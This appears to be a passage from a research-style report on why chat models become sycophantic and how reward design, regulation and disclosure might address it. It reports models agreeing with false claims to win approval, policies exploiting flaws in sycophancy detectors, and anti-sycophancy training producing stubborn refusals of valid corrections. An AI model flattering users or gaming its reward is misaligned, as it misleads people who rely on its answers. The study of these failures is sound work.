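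A developer could instead ask real users a week later whether the advice worked. Fewer people would answer, and some would never discover that the advice was wrong.

### Rebalancing the preference data

A developer who already has the ratings can change how much each one counts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference data by whether the user's claim was valid, what it was about and how open the user seemed to disagreement. The developer would then reweight the data so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correction. The researchers did not train a model on reweighted data.

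Reweighting the training comparisons could help if a reward model can't separate agreement from correctness. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time when the user is right and 45% of the time when the user is wrong. If users are right 90% of the time, the agreeing answer wins 67.5% of comparisons, and a reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones learns a bonus of 0.73 for agreeing with anyone. Giving true and false claims equal total weight would reduce the bonus to 0.30. Removing it completely would require giving false claims four times the total weight of true ones, and the reward model would then no longer favour agreement with users who are right.

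A reward model that can recognise false claims would learn the two preferences separately, so reweighting would help it much less. Reweighting also can't correct bad judgements. Chatbot Arena voters tended to prefer answers that validated invalid moral claims, so giving those votes more weight would make the reward worse. The developer would have to relabel or remove them, but in the experiments with simulated users, filtering out harmful conversations sometimes taught the model subtler forms of the same behaviour.

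### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward itself. When a prompt contains a false claim, the developer subtracts an amount λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y)$$

Here *A* is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. The reward stays the same when the user's claim is true. The goal is to stop training from making the policy agree with falsehoods more often than the base policy did. The smallest penalty that achieves this is

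$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

where *m*<sub>agree</sub> and *m*<sub>correct</sub> are, as before, the averages of *e*<sup>βr</sup> within the two groups of answers. If every answer within a group has the same reward, λ* equals the reward gap. A 55% preference for agreement produces a gap of 0.20, so a penalty of 0.20 cancels it exactly. A policy that agreed 30% of the time before training then still agrees 30% of the time afterwards, however strong the optimisation pressure.

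| Penalty | Agreement at β = 5 | Agreement at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 76% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 54% |
| 0.20 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.30 | 21% | 14% |

The penalty moves probability from agreeing answers to corrections but doesn't change the relative probabilities within either group, so the policy can still learn to write clearer corrections or avoid rude ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training. It keeps whatever sycophancy the base policy had, so it isn't necessarily honest.

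The average reward gap can be a poor guide to how large the penalty should be. In the earlier example where one agreeing answer in 100 scores far above the corrections, the formula gives a penalty of zero at β = 10 but about 0.09 at β = 15. A developer who increases the optimisation pressure should therefore recalculate the penalty.

Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not work for new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that holds the average rate of agreement at its original level. Agreement on individual prompts can still rise or fall sharply. For example, if two equally common prompts have reward gaps of 0.40 and 0, the base policy agrees 30% of the time on each, and β is 10, the single penalty would be about 0.285. Agreement would rise to 58% on the first prompt and fall to 2% on the second.

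Shapira and colleagues proved these results but did not train a model with the penalty. They left open how well the penalty would preserve the other benefits of learning from preferences.

### Detecting agreement reliably

To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know whether the user's claim is false and whether the answer endorses it. Both can be hard to establish, because users often imply a belief without stating it and an answer can support a belief by leaving things out. Shapira and colleagues suggest detecting this with an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity, but warn that optimisation may exploit the detector's mistakes.

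Even a fairly accurate detector could fail this way. Before training, the same policy agrees 30% of the time, with a reward gap of 0.20 and β at 10. If the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, the missed answers make up 3% of the policy's output. The developer could raise the penalty until the detector found no agreement, but the trained policy would still agree 24% of the time, always in wording that the detector missed.

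Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a related penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to score how sycophantic an answer was. They scaled this score so that it varied about three quarters as much as the reward, then subtracted it from the reward.

Papadatos and Freedman had a chat model write up to 32 pieces of feedback on each of 300 poems, and kept the highest-scoring one. The user sometimes said they liked the poem and sometimes that they disliked it. Choosing from more candidates made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward, and less under the penalised reward. The researchers only selected among existing answers and did not train a policy, which might have learned to fool the probe. They left for later work whether the penalty harms the model's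 other abilities.

Later results with this kind of method were mixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports removing the internal pattern that separates agreement from disagreement in five reward models. The study measured how often a reward model that had preferred the right answer switched when the user suggested a wrong one. Across four sets of questions, this rate fell significantly in 12 of 20 comparisons, in one case from 36.5% to 16.0%. But for one model it rose from 75.6% to 88.7% on mathematics questions. A developer would need to test the correction on each reward model and subject before relying on it.

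A single answer may not be enough to tell whether agreement is sycophantic, because the model might have given the same answer to anyone. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (*From Constitutions to Control*, 2026) therefore remove the user's opinion from the prompt and generate new answers. An AI judge compares these with the original answer and scores whether the substance changed. This takes more computing than reading one answer, but the judge doesn't need to know, for example, whether a poem is good.

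Gaebler and colleagues used this score as one criterion in a reward with many. They tested it on Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, asking each model to rate texts that the user claimed to like or dislike. A larger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the influence of the user's opinion in all three models. The models had trained on poems and mathematical solutions, and the improvement carried over to arguments. Some influence remained, partly because the judge's scores were imprecise. The researchers trained the models to imitate the best answers from a fixed set, so the result doesn't show how well the penalty would work under reinforcement learning.

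In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning. They gave models evidence for one side of a question, then had a user who claimed authority insist on an opinion. The reward compared each answer with what the model had said about the same evidence without pressure. The evidence contradicted the user in half of the examples and supported the user in the other half, so a model couldn't score well by always disagreeing.

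This reward had five parts, including a penalty for hedging and for endorsing the user's asserted opinion. It reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, and by up to 17 points on an outside test in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Without safeguards, training drifted towards short, noncommittal replies. The researchers prevented this by doing supervised fine-tuning first and strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

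*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reduces sycophancy without needing to detect agreement. It adapts Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule for surveys in which nobody can check the answers. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, and accurate predictions of others' answers. On one dataset, training with this reward cut sycophancy from 23% to 4% and raised accuracy from 80% to 93% when the prompt included the user's statement. It worked as well as rewarding known correct answers. The reason is unclear, because rewarding the predictions alone reduced sycophancy almost as much.

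### Counting approval only above a threshold

Developers who want to keep user approval in the reward could limit when it counts. After their chat model began saying goodbye for no reason, Han and colleagues suggested rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also had a high helpfulness score. They expected the helpfulness model to give a farewell a high score at the natural end of a conversation but not after every message. They left the idea for future work.

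In the earlier example with invented scores, the answer that agreed with the user's mistake scored only 0.6 for helpfulness. It still beat the correction by 0.96 to 0.76 when hearts had a weight of 0.3. If hearts count only for answers with a helpfulness score of at least 0.8, the agreeing answer falls to 0.42 and loses, and increasing the weight on hearts can't make it win. If the threshold were 0.5, both answers would qualify and the agreeing one would win again.

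A fixed threshold is hard to choose, because a score of 0.8 might be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. It might be better to count hearts only for answers nearly as helpful as the best candidate for that prompt. The developer would then have to score the same answers with both reward models, whereas Meta used separate prompts for each.

The threshold also depends on how well the helpfulness model scores answers. It should work against needless goodbyes and obvious factual errors. It would do little in a moral dispute if annotators' ratings had already trained the helpfulness model to score validation more highly. Among the answers that pass, rewarding hearts would still favour the most pleasing one.

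### Grading criteria for AI judges

A developer can replace human raters with an AI judge, but the judge's instructions may reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this in the second part of their study. They started with 3,602 values from real conversations with AI and looked for 20 likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. These included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony.

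They asked Claude Opus to turn each value into a grading rubric without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics still rewarded sycophancy almost directly. The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers also made an opposite rubric for each value, which suppressed it.

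They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric for 1,000 steps. The rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the values emphasised and 36.93% with them suppressed, compared with 37.89% under a neutral judge. For all 20 values, the rate was higher when the value was emphasised than when it was suppressed. The largest difference was 5.98 percentage points, for supportiveness.

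The average difference grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further. But emphasising 20 randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment therefore gives developers a good reason to check their rubrics but provides little evidence of how often ordinary rubrics increase sycophancy.

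An instruction against sycophancy may not be enough to keep it out of the reward. Gaebler and colleagues turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude into 329 separate criteria. They asked each of three models to rank answers according to the constitution, then worked out how much weight the rankings gave to each criterion. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, although the constitution discourages it, close to zero for Qwen, and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's error would have been hard to see in a single overall score, but separate weights let the researchers find the faulty one and reverse it.

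### What a better reward may not reach

Some sycophancy comes from what a model reads just before it answers. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The rate rose in every model, though by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

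Without any profile, rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. The model therefore mattered far more than the profile did on average, and the lowest rates suggest that training can nearly eliminate this behaviour on a fixed test. It is unclear from the study which part of training made the difference.

Adding a long past conversation in which a user revealed a personality also raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when the conversation was with a different user. A long technical conversation placed between the matching profile and the question cut the total increase to 2.42 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that products with a memory should summarise profiles differently, or leave them out when a question calls for factual correction. The users were synthetic and revealed their views unusually clearly, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use.

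A developer could include such profiles in the prompts used for reinforcement learning, so that the reward could act on how they affect the model's answers. Testing the reward only on prompts without profiles would not show whether it does this.

Changes to the preference stage also do not affect earlier training, and Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy was already present before that stage. Switching to automatically checked answers did not solve the problem either. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 finished training with verifiable rewards, and sycophancy rose during that stage in five of six comparisons. Most of the increases were small, but OLMo 3's tendency to echo users' opinions rose by 11.7 points. Yang and colleagues argue that developers should start with the pretraining and fine-tuning data.

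Part of what looks like flattery may be a general tendency to give too much weight to claims in the prompt, rather than an attempt to win approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, told four frontier models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. In both cases they told the models that only factual accuracy counted. A user's false suggestion swayed the models by about the same amount either way. The models were also more likely to accept a false claim from an apparently reliable source than from the user. Removing thumbs ratings from the reward wouldn't necessarily fix this tendency.

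### When correction becomes stubbornness

Training against sycophancy can produce a model that disagrees when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the term "inappropriate pushback" for a strong challenge to a valid claim. Such pushback can cause serious harm, for example by discouraging someone from a correct medical decision. A test that counts only inappropriate agreement will miss it.

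Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both kinds of error. They had the user object without giving a reason when a model answered correctly, and they supplied evidence for the right answer when it answered wrongly. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

Researchers used direct preference optimisation to train four small models on examples of holding firm. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to unsupported objections 32.9 points less often after this training. It also became 53.7 points less likely to correct a mistake when shown a reference note, and 48.9 points less likely when the user presented the same evidence as their own view. Qwen3-8B rarely gave in before the training and did so more often afterwards.

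Training on both behaviours together worked better but still failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers found that many of the same internal components support both, which may explain why the behaviours are hard to separate.

An earlier study found the same problem with supervised fine-tuning. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took questions that models had answered wrongly and had a user tentatively suggest the right answer. Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these suggestions. The study's own method, which used reinforcement learning to improve the models' reasoning, raised acceptance to between 64.8% and 79.6%, so the trade-off between reducing sycophancy and accepting correct suggestions isn't fixed.

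Frontier models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also turned down useful corrections. The suggestion was correct in half of the questions, yet when it came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. System prompts that warned the models against deferring to the user made them less likely to adopt suggestions from both the user and the trustworthy source.

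Developers need to test a remedy for flattery on users who are right as well as users who are wrong, and vary whether the user offers evidence. For feedback on people's work, the test should include both good and bad work. Gaebler and colleagues score excessive harshness and excessive softness separately, so the two faults don't cancel out in an average.

The results also need to be weighted by how often each case occurs. Suppose a model agrees with 40% of false claims and 90% of true ones, and a remedy lowers these rates to 10% and 45%. A sycophancy test limited to false claims would show a fourfold improvement. But if 90% of users' claims are true, the model's overall error rate would rise from 13% to about 50%.

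## What developers publish and what the law requires

The largest developers disclose that they train on material from users, but they seldom disclose how much users' approval counts in the reward. California, New York and Washington have passed laws against some of the ways chatbots flatter children or keep them talking. Those laws govern how a chatbot behaves rather than what its developer rewarded in training, and their rules on flattery and engagement start in 2027. European Union officials can ask what a model is designed to optimise for, but the developer doesn't have to tell the public.

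### What developers disclose about user feedback

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 lists information from users among the training data. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real ChatGPT traffic and used the score as a reward to reduce it. The card does not specify a weight for that reward or for users' ratings. OpenAI was more open about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings after it withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but it did not publish the weights then either.

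Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists paid contractors, data-labelling firms and users who opted in as sources of training data. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists data from users of its products and from their interactions with its models. Neither company says in these cards how much weight, if any, it gives users' ratings.

Meta's model card for Llama 4 mentions people's interactions with Meta AI, and Meta's researchers have published far more detail in papers. Han and colleagues gave the exact weights they put on heart reactions, and Nie and colleagues explained why they rejected hearts and thumbs as a direct reward. Both papers describe particular projects, so they don't establish how Meta trains its main assistant today.

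Ai2, the non-profit that develops the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, releases its training data, which include no thumbs ratings or records of return visits. Ai2 can be open more easily than a company with a large consumer product, because it has few user reactions to keep private.

A list of data sources doesn't show whether a company trains on user approval, and neither does the absence of any mention of ratings. A developer can use a conversation as a prompt, as an example to imitate, or as a label for a reward model, and only the last of these trains the policy to get favourable reactions from users.

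### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 US states and territories addressed training in a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the companion app makers Chai and Replika (Attorneys General, 2025). California and Texas are not among the signatories listed in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

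The officials wrote that RLHF is known to favour answers that match users' beliefs over truthful ones, citing the Anthropic team's 2023 study. Citing OpenAI, they added that giving RLHF "too much influence", for example by basing rewards on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, can make a model more sycophantic than its developer intended.

This account is only partly right. Raters in the 2023 study also favoured truthful answers, and the letter conflates RLHF with one possible source of its reward. OpenAI believed that its main reward had been restraining sycophancy. If that reward was also based on human judgements, reducing the influence of RLHF as a whole could have made the model worse.

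The letter sought 16 safeguards, and several bear on training or release:

- training in the company's sycophancy policies for everyone who provides RLHF
- tests for harmful sycophancy before release, with a public commitment to release the results before rollout
- separation of revenue optimisation from decisions about safety
- independent audits that state and federal regulators can review
- publication of specific changes to training data, fine-tuning and evaluation after a company detects sycophantic outputs

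The first would work for paid annotators but hardly for the millions of users who might press a thumbs-up. The last comes closest to disclosing the reward, though a company would have to provide it only after something had gone wrong. None of the 16 covers whether user ratings count toward the reward or how heavily.

The letter was a warning and didn't have the force of an order. It argued that existing law required companies to warn of risks, avoid selling defective products and refrain from unfair or deceptive practices. It asked each company to confirm its commitment to the safeguards by 16 January 2026, email its response to four named officials and offer times for a meeting. It didn't ask the companies to publish their replies, so outsiders would learn what a company had promised only if the company or the officials released its reply.

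*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states went on to sue OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection laws. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which a letter can't. These could include reward weights if a court finds them relevant, although the court may keep them sealed.

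### What the chatbot laws govern

In *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) count 98 chatbot-specific bills in 34 states. By the end of July, 16 states had passed such laws, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature. Several states focused on minors because a White House order discouraging state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

The laws fall into five kinds, and a single law often contains more than one.

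| What the law governs | Example | Does it reach the training reward? | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | New York bars flattery and sycophancy towards minors | Only through the finished model's answers | Users, and the attorney general in an investigation |
| Design | California limits children to two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting | No | Children and parents |
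| Reporting | Washington requires operators to publish their protocol for users at risk of suicide | No | The public |
| Audit | California requires outside audits of child safety | Only if the auditor needs training records | The auditor, with summaries for others |
| Training | California limits the use of children's personal information | It may limit whose ratings a developer can use | The auditor |

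A law that limited the weight on return visits would fit neither the engagement category nor the training category in Gluck and Fryc's tracker. The engagement category covers rules that, for instance, stop a chatbot from urging users to stay, discouraging breaks or rewarding long sessions. The training category covers rules that restrict the data a provider may use.

### Washington's rule on engagement

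Washington's *ESHB 2225*, signed in March 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots that minors use to take "reasonable measures" against manipulative engagement techniques. These are techniques that cause the chatbot to begin or prolong an emotional relationship with the child, such as reminding the child to come back for emotional support. An earlier draft would have banned the techniques outright, so the later wording gives an operator more room to argue that it tried to prevent them.

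Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in the same month, both banning manipulative engagement. California's 2025 law, SB 243, requires break reminders for minors but has no comparable ban, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the two newer laws as extending regulation to engagement optimisation.

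"Engagement optimisation" has a narrower meaning under Washington's law than in machine learning. Suppose a developer rewards a model for return visits, and the model learns that praising homework brings students back. If the model never asks them to return and forms no emotional relationship with them, the developer may comply with the law while still training on engagement. The law also may not cover some general chatbots, since Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists general virtual assistants among the exclusions.

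### The definition that California dropped

California's legislature considered twin bills in 2026, AB 2023 in the Assembly and SB 1119 in the Senate. Both defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". An answer was "excessively sycophantic" if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices, and operators would have had to prevent children from receiving such answers. The Senate bill still contained the definitions in July, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analysed it.

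This definition would have made the reward relevant evidence, because a prosecutor trying to show that validation had the purpose or effect of optimising engagement would naturally have looked at what the developer rewarded and what it measured in A/B tests. But the definition fitted sycophancy poorly. It did not depend on whether the user was right, so it could have covered sound advice that happened to keep people chatting. It could also have missed a model that agreed with falsehoods because annotators preferred such answers, if this had no effect on engagement.

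Neither definition became law. CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026) records that the Assembly bill went to the inactive file on 30 August at the request of Senator Padilla, who wrote SB 1119. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported SB 1119.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child. It doesn't contain the word "sycophantic". It also requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. These rules take effect on 1 July 2027.

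A prosecutor can now look for flattery in a transcript without proving why the model produced it. But the flattery rule covers praise and not false agreement, which researchers have found to be a separate behaviour. The rule plainly applies if a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that their clumsy poem is a masterpiece, but probably doesn't if the same child says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the chatbot agrees.

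Adults may benefit as well, because an operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must give everyone the protections meant for children. The law also requires memory of past conversations to be off by default for children, which may reduce the extra agreement that models show when they have a profile of the user.

### New York's broader ban

New York's law is stricter as written. Governor Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 unsafe features that operators may not provide to minors, including outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, except for narrow uses such as customer service, so it should cover ordinary chat models.

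The law defines neither flattery nor sycophancy. Agreeing with a user that 18 − 12 is 5 could count, but so might telling a nervous teenager that a decent essay is wonderful. The attorney general can issue regulations that clarify the terms. Until then, operators have good reason to be cautious, and a cautious operator might produce a model that withholds deserved encouragement.

Another of the 12 features is outputs that optimise engagement in ways that "supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails. This is the closest New York comes to regulating the reward used in training, but the wording still concerns outputs. Its effect also depends on which guardrails the operator has. If a company has no safeguard against excessive praise, a model that praises a child excessively to keep them talking would not supersede any guardrail, although the separate ban on flattery would still apply.

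New York also bars chatbots from using personal matters or health information that a minor shared in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. This should make it harder for a model to recognise vulnerable children and treat them differently, as the chatbots trained on simulated users' feedback did. However, a model can still pick up cues within a single conversation.

### How much pressure the laws put on training

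A developer could meet all three states' requirements without changing the reward. It could give children's accounts a system prompt that forbids flattery, or run a second model that blocks flattering answers. Either approach would leave the underlying model as agreeable as before, and age-verified adults would continue to use it.

The penalties could still make retraining worthwhile. California allows up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a negligent update flattered 100,000 children in California and a court treated that as one violation per child, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. New York allows up to $25,000 per violation. A developer facing such penalties would want to check whether its reward was causing the problem, even if it wasn't required to.

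New York's attorney general can also seek the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of any algorithm trained on it. This remedy depends on how the company got the data, so rewarding a model for winning approval would not by itself trigger it.

The California provisions that come closest to regulating reward signals are about privacy. From July 2027, an operator may use a child's personal information gathered through the chatbot only as necessary for a few purposes, such as providing the service the child requested, keeping users safe or complying with the law. A thumbs-up tied to a child's account is probably personal information, and training a reward model on it to increase engagement seems hard to justify as necessary. A company might argue that improving the model is part of maintaining the service, or it might remove identifying details from the ratings first. Courts have not yet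 considered either approach. Even a strict reading would only keep children's ratings out of the training data, without changing how much weight everyone else's ratings receive.

### Who sees a California audit

SB 1119 also requires operators to have an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before they first make a companion chatbot public if that is later, and every two years after that. The auditor can see all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit. If an operator claimed to have trained its model against flattery, the auditor could reasonably ask how, and might then see the reward and its weights. But the auditor doesn't have to ask, because the audit tests compliance with the law, which doesn't mention rewards.

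Very little of this would reach anyone else. The operator keeps the full report and may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take them off the premises. The attorney general receives a summary and can obtain the report itself only for cause, with trade secrets blacked out. The public gets a high-level summary on the operator's website.

The final law omits three provisions that were in the July version of the bill. They would have sent every report to the attorney general, required an annual public report on the audits, and given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which probably excludes most specialist companion apps, where users' approval may matter most to the business.

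Starting in July 2027, operators must assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. The assessment must summarise any tests for severe psychological harm, among other harms, and describe the methods, but it needn't include a sycophancy score. Operators must document the assessment but need publish only a child safety policy that describes their protections in general terms. The lack of independent, verifiable safety testing that JCOTS identified in August 2026 will therefore continue for some time.

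### General duties to document AI models

Other laws require documentation from AI developers whether or not children use their products. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether the data contain personal information and what types of labels were used for any labelled data. Since the law counts fine-tuning as training, it should cover a collection of messages labelled by whether users gave them a heart. Readers of the summary might then learn that the developer uses hearts as labels, but not how much they count in the reward.

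SB 53, California's law on the most powerful models, is less useful here. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and to release a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law doesn't require them to disclose reward weights or test for sycophancy, and flattery that harms people one at a time would rarely meet its definition of a catastrophe.

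The EU's AI Act has the most direct requirement. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation of their training methods, their main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. A provider that trains on thumbs-up ratings would find it hard to document all this fully without mentioning them. However, the Act does not explicitly require the numerical weight given to each objective, so a provider might be able to list only "helpfulness, safety and user satisfaction" unless officials asked for more.

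National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request this documentation but must keep trade secrets confidential. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter set of information to help them use it safely. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

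The European public gets a summary of the training content. In the Commission's template, providers state whether they trained the model on users' interactions with it and whether they used data from their other products. The template covers post-training as well as pretraining. A yes would confirm that the provider used user data, but would not distinguish conversations used as prompts from reactions used as rewards. It is also unclear whether a provider must count data that trained only a separate reward model, since the policy is not trained directly on those data.

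### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The agency asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they process what users type, and how they test for harm before and after release. The topics it announced don't include reward models or the weight given to user feedback. A company that trains on return visits might have to mention this to explain how it profits from engagement, but one that uses engagement only to choose between finished models could describe its business without discussing training. The companies' answers go to the agency, which can publish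 its findings but must protect trade secrets.

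## What a disclosure of training methods would need to include

To judge whether a developer trained a chat model to please people, an outsider has to know whose reactions counted, how much weight they had and how the model's answers changed as a result. A developer that says only "We use user feedback" has answered just part of the first question. In the invented example with hearts, the policy agreed with a mistake 11% of the time when the weight was 0.1 and 76% of the time when it was 0.3. A developer using either weight could truthfully say that it trains on helpfulness and user feedback.

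Published statements about training methods are often vague. Meta writes in a public notice about its training data that the data may include what people provide when they interact with its AI, and that it sometimes "applies labels for training and evaluating models". This wording could cover both a user's heart reaction and a note that the text is in Spanish.

A useful disclosure would have ten items. Each one follows from a way in which approval can turn into flattery.

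### Where the judgements come from

The developer should list every source of feedback and the share each one supplies, with separate figures for the labels that train the reward models and for the prompts on which those models score the policy. Annotators could supply 90% of all labels while a reward model that predicts users' heart reactions scores every request for personal advice. Breaking the shares down by subject would let an outsider check whether user approval is the main training signal in conversations where no program can check the answer.

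Developers would also need to disclose the instructions given to raters, including which criterion takes priority when helpfulness and truth conflict. They would need to disclose who wrote the prompts as well, because Shapira and colleagues expect people to favour agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts. An outsider with the instructions could test this by comparing raters who wrote the prompts with independent raters.

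Response rates show how far to trust the ratings. If 1% of users rate an answer and 67% of them approve, the share of all users who liked it could be anywhere from 0.67% to 99.67%. The developer could narrow that range by asking a random sample of the users who didn't rate it. Response rates for each kind of conversation would also show outsiders whether a few emotional kinds account for most of the heart reactions.

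The developer should also explain how it turned reactions into labels. Meta's heart model labelled a response 0 if it got no reaction, so a correct answer that people read but didn't react to counted against similar answers. The developer should disclose any resampling too, because resampling changes what the scores mean. Han and colleagues report an average heart score of 0.0221 for their baseline model, which looks like a 2.2% chance of a heart, but the real rate was about 0.1%. Readers can allow for the difference because the researchers disclosed their resampling.

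### How strongly approval counts

If a developer published only one number, it should probably be the difference in average reward between answers that agree with false claims and answers that correct them. This gap shows, before the policy is trained, whether the reward favours agreement. To measure it, the developer would collect both kinds of answer to claims it knows to be false and score them with the full reward used in training. The test by Shapira and colleagues, which uses 64 answers of each kind per prompt, is a workable template. The disclosure should include the scores of the best answers of each kind as well as the averages, because a few very high scores can determine the outcome under strong optimisation. It should also include results for true claims, because a reward that penalised all agreement would look excellent on false claims alone.

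Outsiders could repeat this test without a copy of the reward model. They would write their own claims and answers and send them to the developer, who would return the scores.

A disclosure of reward weights would also need to give the spread of the scores they multiply, because a score's influence on the reward depends on both. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and approval a weight of 0.1. Among answers to the same prompt, the standard deviation is 0.2 for helpfulness scores and 2 for approval scores. Multiplying by the weights gives standard deviations of 0.14 for helpfulness and 0.20 for approval. If the two scores are uncorrelated, approval accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the total reward, even though its weight is only a seventh as large. Average scores can't replace the spread in a disclosure because their level is arbitrary.

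If a reward system is too complicated to describe with a table of weights, its developers could report how often the highest-scoring answer changes when they remove the engagement reward. If each reward scores its own set of prompts, as in Meta's hearts experiment, the disclosure would also need to give the share of prompts in each set.

Predicting behaviour from the gap and the weights also requires knowing the optimisation pressure. The developer should state the strength of the drift penalty and how far the finished policy moved from the base policy, or the number of candidates and rounds if it used best-of-*N* selection. It should report the distance separately for prompts with false claims, since a policy can switch to full agreement on those without changing the overall average much. An outsider who also knows how often the base policy agreed could then roughly predict how often the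 trained model agrees and test the prediction on the released product.

### What changed in the model

The most direct evidence is an ablation, which compares models trained with and without each engagement signal. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on reinforcement learning, recommends documenting how the designers ran such tests and which metrics they rejected, and measuring behaviour that the reward doesn't include. That last recommendation is essential here, and agreement with false claims would be a suitable measure.

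A disclosure would need more than averages over all users, because these can hide harmful advice to a small susceptible group. If that group made up 2% of users, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would include about 200 with its members. That is enough to estimate a rate of harmful advice near 50% to within about seven percentage points, but identifying the group is harder than collecting the sample.

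The disclosure has to cover the launch decision, because release tests can select for flattery even when training doesn't. It should list the metrics, any thresholds set in advance, the number of candidates compared, the results that can block a launch, and the people who may overrule those results. An outsider could then check whether a bad sycophancy score can block the launch of a popular model.

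The disclosure also needs to list what changed in each version, including feedback sources, weights, instructions and release tests. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that it had expected the change to be subtle, had not announced it proactively and had put too little about it in the release notes. A dated list would let outsiders match a shift in behaviour to a change in training. If several changes arrived together, outsiders would still need the ablations to tell which one caused the shift.

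### Two real documents measured against the list

Meta's 2025 paper on hearts and OpenAI's May 2025 post are among the most candid accounts large developers have published of training on user reactions. In the table, "partly" means that the document gives some of the item but omits something an outsider would need.

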